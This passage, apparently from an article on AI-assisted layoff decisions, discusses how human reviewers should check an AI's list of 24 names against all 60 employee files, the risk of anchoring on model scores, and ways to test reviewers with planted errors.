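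So review helped, but it worked better when people could look beyond the AI's suggestions. Layoff reviewers need all 60 files, because with only the 24 files of the people on the list, they can object to a name but can't tell whether someone else should have been on it.

Reviewers may also simply approve what they see. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a model's score can anchor their judgement and that unsupported reasons can look authoritative. But frequent overruling isn't a sign of good review either. The same article cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which hires were worse on average where managers appeared to make more exceptions. That study looked at hiring and predates today's language models, but it is a good reason to make reviewers write down why they change a name.

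A company can test how well its reviewers check the AI's list. Two managers could each rank the team before they see the list, then explain every large disagreement. HR could give them a practice list with a few deliberate errors, such as a yearly call total that ignores four months of leave, and count how many they catch. Reviewers who approve all 24 names in 20 minutes have spent an average of 50 seconds on each person.
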